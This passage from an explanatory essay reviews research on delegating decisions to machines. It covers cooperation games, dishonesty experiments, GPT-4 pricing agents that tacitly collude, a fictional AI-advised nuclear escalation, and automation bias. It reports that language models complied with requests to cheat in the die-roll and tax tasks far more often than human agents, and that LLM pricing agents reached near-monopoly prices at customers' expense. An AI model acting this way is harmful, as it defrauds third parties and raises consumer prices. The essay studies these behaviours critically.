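It is also doubtful that the machine itself matters here, because deciding in advance seems to have been enough to make people fairer in earlier experiments. In those experiments, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe, Celso de Melo and his co-authors found that people behaved more fairly when they programmed a machine to act for them. They found the same when people only wrote down beforehand what they would do in every situation.

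A larger experiment by some of the same researchers gave a less favourable result. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) studied 115 groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50% chance of losing everything if the group fell short. Each group played the game twice, the second time unexpectedly, and those who had programmed an agent could change it between games.

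When players could give 0, 2 or 4 a round, groups that delegated gave more than groups that played for themselves, but did not reach the target significantly more often. When players could also give 1 or 3, 91% of the groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of those that delegated.

Delegating groups did badly because they could not correct their contributions during the game. People who see the account at 76 before the last round can add the 4 needed to reach the target of 80. The agents' owners had to guess beforehand what the group would need, so some groups gave far too much and others just missed the target. A group that reaches 78 has paid almost the full amount but faces the same risk as a group that gave nothing.

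Delegation seemed to make people more persistent. After failing in the first game, people with agents raised their contributions, while groups that played for themselves and failed tended to give less than those that had succeeded. Only seven groups playing for themselves failed the first game, so the comparison rests on very few cases. Giving less wasn't necessarily a mistake, because at a 50% risk, a player in a group that gives nothing keeps 20 on average, the same as she would keep by contributing her fair share to a successful effort.

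### Easier to cheat

Fixing a rule in advance can also make people behave worse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) showed participants ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported. Reporting these rolls honestly earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them. Those who used the program instructed it by writing a rule for each number, choosing one of three sets of example reports to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

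| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing rules | about 75% |
| By choosing training examples | about 50% |
| By setting the dial | about 15% |

In a second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of lying. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell the program, or admit to herself, that it should report a 2 as a 6.

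The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only one as honest, so people who set it at random would have looked honest about 14% of the time. The researchers found the same pattern in the numbers the programs reported, but random settings would inflate those too. The fall from 95% to 75% is stronger evidence, because participants who wrote a dishonest rule had to state the lie explicitly.

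So delegation raised cooperation in one kind of experiment and lowered honesty in another. One explanation is that people who delegate don't have to act in the moment. That would spare them the temptation and anger that reduce cooperation in the collective-risk game, but also the discomfort of lying that limits cheating in the die-roll task. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists the overall effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question.

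People don't necessarily resent a partner's choice to delegate. In an experiment in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants treated a partner about equally well whether the partner had chosen to hand a decision to a language model or the model had taken over at random.

### Who refuses a bad order?

The programs in the die-roll studies did only what their owners set them to do. To study the machine's own behavior, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human agents and language models. They found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked human agents to. In a similar tax-reporting task, people intended a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare slightly more, 85.0%.

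The agents' responses differed much more. When the instructions asked for full cheating, human agents complied in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, even though they lost money by refusing. Language models complied in about 95% of cases in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. An owner who hires a person to do something dishonest may therefore be refused when a machine would have complied.

Developers have since replaced all four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so current models may refuse more often. In the die-roll task, general reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the owner's request worked best, but someone must foresee each way of cheating.

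### Prices that nobody chose

A machine can also cause harm without being given a dishonest order. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues studied two pricing programs that used Q-learning. Such a program estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge in each situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and adjusts its estimates based on the profits that follow. The two programs learned to charge more than the competitive price (the Nash equilibrium price in a single round), although nobody had told them to collude.

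Many people doubted that the result mattered in practice, because these programs needed long and costly training and competitors could exploit them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) therefore repeated the experiment with language models, which need no extra training.

Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could write notes for its next round. The prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit. It did not mention collusion, give the formula linking prices to sales or indicate that the rival was also a machine.

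In the basic version, a firm that charges *p*<sub>1</sub> while its rival charges *p*<sub>2</sub> sells

100e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + 1)

units, and each unit costs 1 to make. This formula gives the following profits per round.

| First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|
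| 1.473 (competitive) | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. When both firms charge it, either can gain 7.5 in one round by cutting its price to 1.66. But if the rival responds and both end up at the competitive price, each earns 11.4 less per round than at the monopoly price, so one round at the competitive price costs more than the cut gained. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two firms can keep prices high without an agreement if each expects the other to punish a cut.

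Across 42 runs, the models typically charged more than the competitive price. One version of the prompt repeated the importance of profit, while the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually sells more. The first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopoly's. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2, so the problem persists in a more capable model.

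The pattern of prices fits a system of rewards and punishments. When one model cut its price, the other tended to charge less for several rounds, and the effect gradually faded. This alone could be simple imitation of the rival's price, so the researchers looked at the models' written plans, which sometimes included warnings against starting a price war. They went back to early rounds, replaced a model's plan with one of these warnings, and let the model choose again. The model then set a substantially higher price.

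The written plan clearly affected the choice here, unlike most of the look-ahead that models wrote down in four-in-a-row. A planted warning about price wars shows how that thought affects the choice, but the models seldom wrote it themselves, mentioning a price war in only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans. Fear of price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but probably not the only one.

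The experiment had no human sellers, so it can't show that machines collude more than people do. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, which found that managers with high cognitive skills also preferred to keep prices high, while less skilled managers favoured undercutting. A shrewd manager might therefore have made the same decision as the machine. But delegation means that a firm's managers can end up with near-monopoly prices without ever having considered whether to charge them.

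The owners also have little reason to object, because if A and B both hand their prices to programs like these, both may earn more while their customers pay for it. Competition law has traditionally focused on agreements between firms, which are hard to find when neither the owners nor the programs have talked to each other. In 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

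*Institutional AI* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an experiment where firms run by language models divided up the markets for several goods without communicating directly. Evidence from real firms is harder to interpret. Fish and colleagues cite a study which found that profit margins grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, but those firms may just have become better at judging what customers would pay.

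### Can leaders who approve every step still lose control?

Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American military officers, argue in *The Machine Beneath* that letting the machine recommend and a person decide may not be a sufficient remedy. They describe a fictional war between the United States and China on 17 May 2024, in which each side has an AI system that advises its leaders but can't order an attack.

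| Time | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| 04:35 | A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship, which sinks with secret weapons on board |
| 04:47 | The American system reports Chinese cyber intrusions and military preparations |
| 05:15 | American leaders follow their system's advice and order a show of force |
| 05:20 | The Chinese system interprets this as preparation for an attack, and Chinese leaders approve a first strike |
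| 06:24 | Both sides have stopped fighting after a limited nuclear exchange that killed millions |

Human leaders approve every attack, each believing they are defending their country. Price and colleagues compare them to drivers who follow a map app without knowing how it picked the route, because the app is usually right. The leaders have only minutes to decide, which is too little time for anyone to explain the system's reasoning. They also can't work out what the other side intends, because its decisions now depend partly on a machine that even the machine's designers don't fully understand. This makes deterrence less reliable, since it works by influencing what an adversary thinks.

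A story can show that such a war is possible but not how likely it is. This one is also an imperfect example of human approval, because the Chinese system could start non-lethal preparations by itself. Those preparations were among the first things to alarm the Americans. If leaders had also needed to approve them, the crisis might have gone differently.

The argument depends on whether people accept bad recommendations. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias and have found it in experiments. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid missed events it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better at monitoring.

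A president deciding on a nuclear strike has far more reason to be careful than a student in a simulator, but she has less time and less chance to learn from experience when the system is wrong. In Kanis's startup experiment, time pressure made people consider fewer kinds of argument.

When a machine's advice improves, people may review it less carefully, and more bad advice can get through as a result. Suppose a system gives bad advice 10% of the time and its users, who know this, catch 80% of the errors. Bad advice then gets through in 2% of cases. If an improved system is wrong only 4% of the time, but its users have come to trust it and catch only 25% of the errors, bad advice gets through in 3% of cases.

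Most of the human agents in Köbis's study refused to cheat, which shows that people can act as a check, but they could see that the order was dishonest. A recommendation to strike first because the enemy is about to attack isn't obviously wrong, and a leader can't judge it without knowing whether the forecast behind it is sound. Human review is therefore most useful when the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the machine and enough time to examine it.

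Human review also weakens commitment. If B's managers must approve every matching price cut, they can decide not to match, so A again has reason to doubt the threat. A government that keeps a person in control of nuclear retaliation accepts some doubt about its threats in return for a chance to stop a mistake.

### Machine prediction and human judgment

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in 2018 that AI mainly makes prediction cheaper, which makes human judgment about what to do with the predictions more valuable. Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay later applied this argument to war and concluded that AI would make people more important, because somebody still has to decide what is worth fighting for.

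Firm A could divide the work this way. Suppose a model forecasts a 40% chance that B will match a price cut. Cutting then earns 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 = 44 on average, more than the 40 from holding. But A's managers may think a price war would also damage the firm's reputation, and they may count that damage as a loss of 20. Cutting is then worth only 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × (20 − 20) = 36, so they should hold. The model can make an excellent forecast without any information about how much the managers care about the firm's reputation.

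This division is sensible when the forecast and the values are separate and people have time to combine them. It doesn't justify people adjusting the forecast itself, since averaging in a human ranking made the best model's predictions worse in the Kickstarter tournament. The division is harder to maintain in a crisis. A leader who hears that missiles will arrive in 73 seconds, as the Americans do in Price's story, still has the right to judge but has very little left to decide.

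Price and colleagues suggest that countries could agree to ban AI systems from even recommending a strategic attack. They also suggest building in delays before each escalation and having the systems recommend talking to the adversary. These measures would preserve the time people need to make a judgment, though a government that fears a first strike may be unwilling to wait.

### When does an AI need formal authority?

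In a 2025 thought experiment, Gans considers what would happen if an AI went beyond prediction and set an organisation's strategy. Gans assumes that AI does best where data is plentiful, while people do best where decisions depend on experience and interpretation.

In the model, the AI either controls a decision or gives advice that managers may ignore. Let *a* be the chance that the AI's choice is right, *m* the chance that the managers' own choice is right, and *r* the chance that they follow its advice. With control, the decision is right with probability *a*. With advice alone, it is right with probability *ra* + (1 − *r*)*m*. Giving the AI control therefore improves the decision by

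(1 − *r*)(*a* − *m*).

Giving an AI control over a decision adds nothing if managers always follow its advice, and does harm if they know better than the AI. Gans illustrates the model with two decisions at a manufacturing firm.

| Decision | *a* | *m* | *r* | Right with advice | Right with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organising the supply chain | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 88.5% | 90% |
| Entering a new market | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 64% | 70% |

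According to Gans, the AI is better at the supply chain, but formal authority matters less there because managers can see that its analysis is good and mostly follow it anyway. Authority would help the AI more in the new market, but Gans gives a human strategist an 80% chance of being right about that decision, so the firm would do better to put the human in charge. He expects formal authority for an AI to be most useful in cases between these two, where it has enough data to be right but not enough of a track record to persuade people.

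Gans's own formulas give control a higher value than this calculation does, because they assume that when managers follow advice, they are no more likely to be right than if they had relied on their own view. Earlier, he says that such advice is as likely to be right as the AI's view. Under his formulas, the new market is still the decision where the AI gains more from control. The full model also counts the benefit of making decisions fit together, which can make control worthwhile even for a strategist who knows less about each decision.

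This argument assumes that managers agree with the AI because its advice is good, but automation bias means they may also agree out of habit. Suppose they follow its advice 95% of the time in an unfamiliar market, where the AI is right half the time and they would be right 70% of the time on their own. They will be right 51% of the time, barely more than if the AI had full control. To find out who is really making such decisions, a firm would have to check how often its managers reject the AI's advice and how often they are right to do so.
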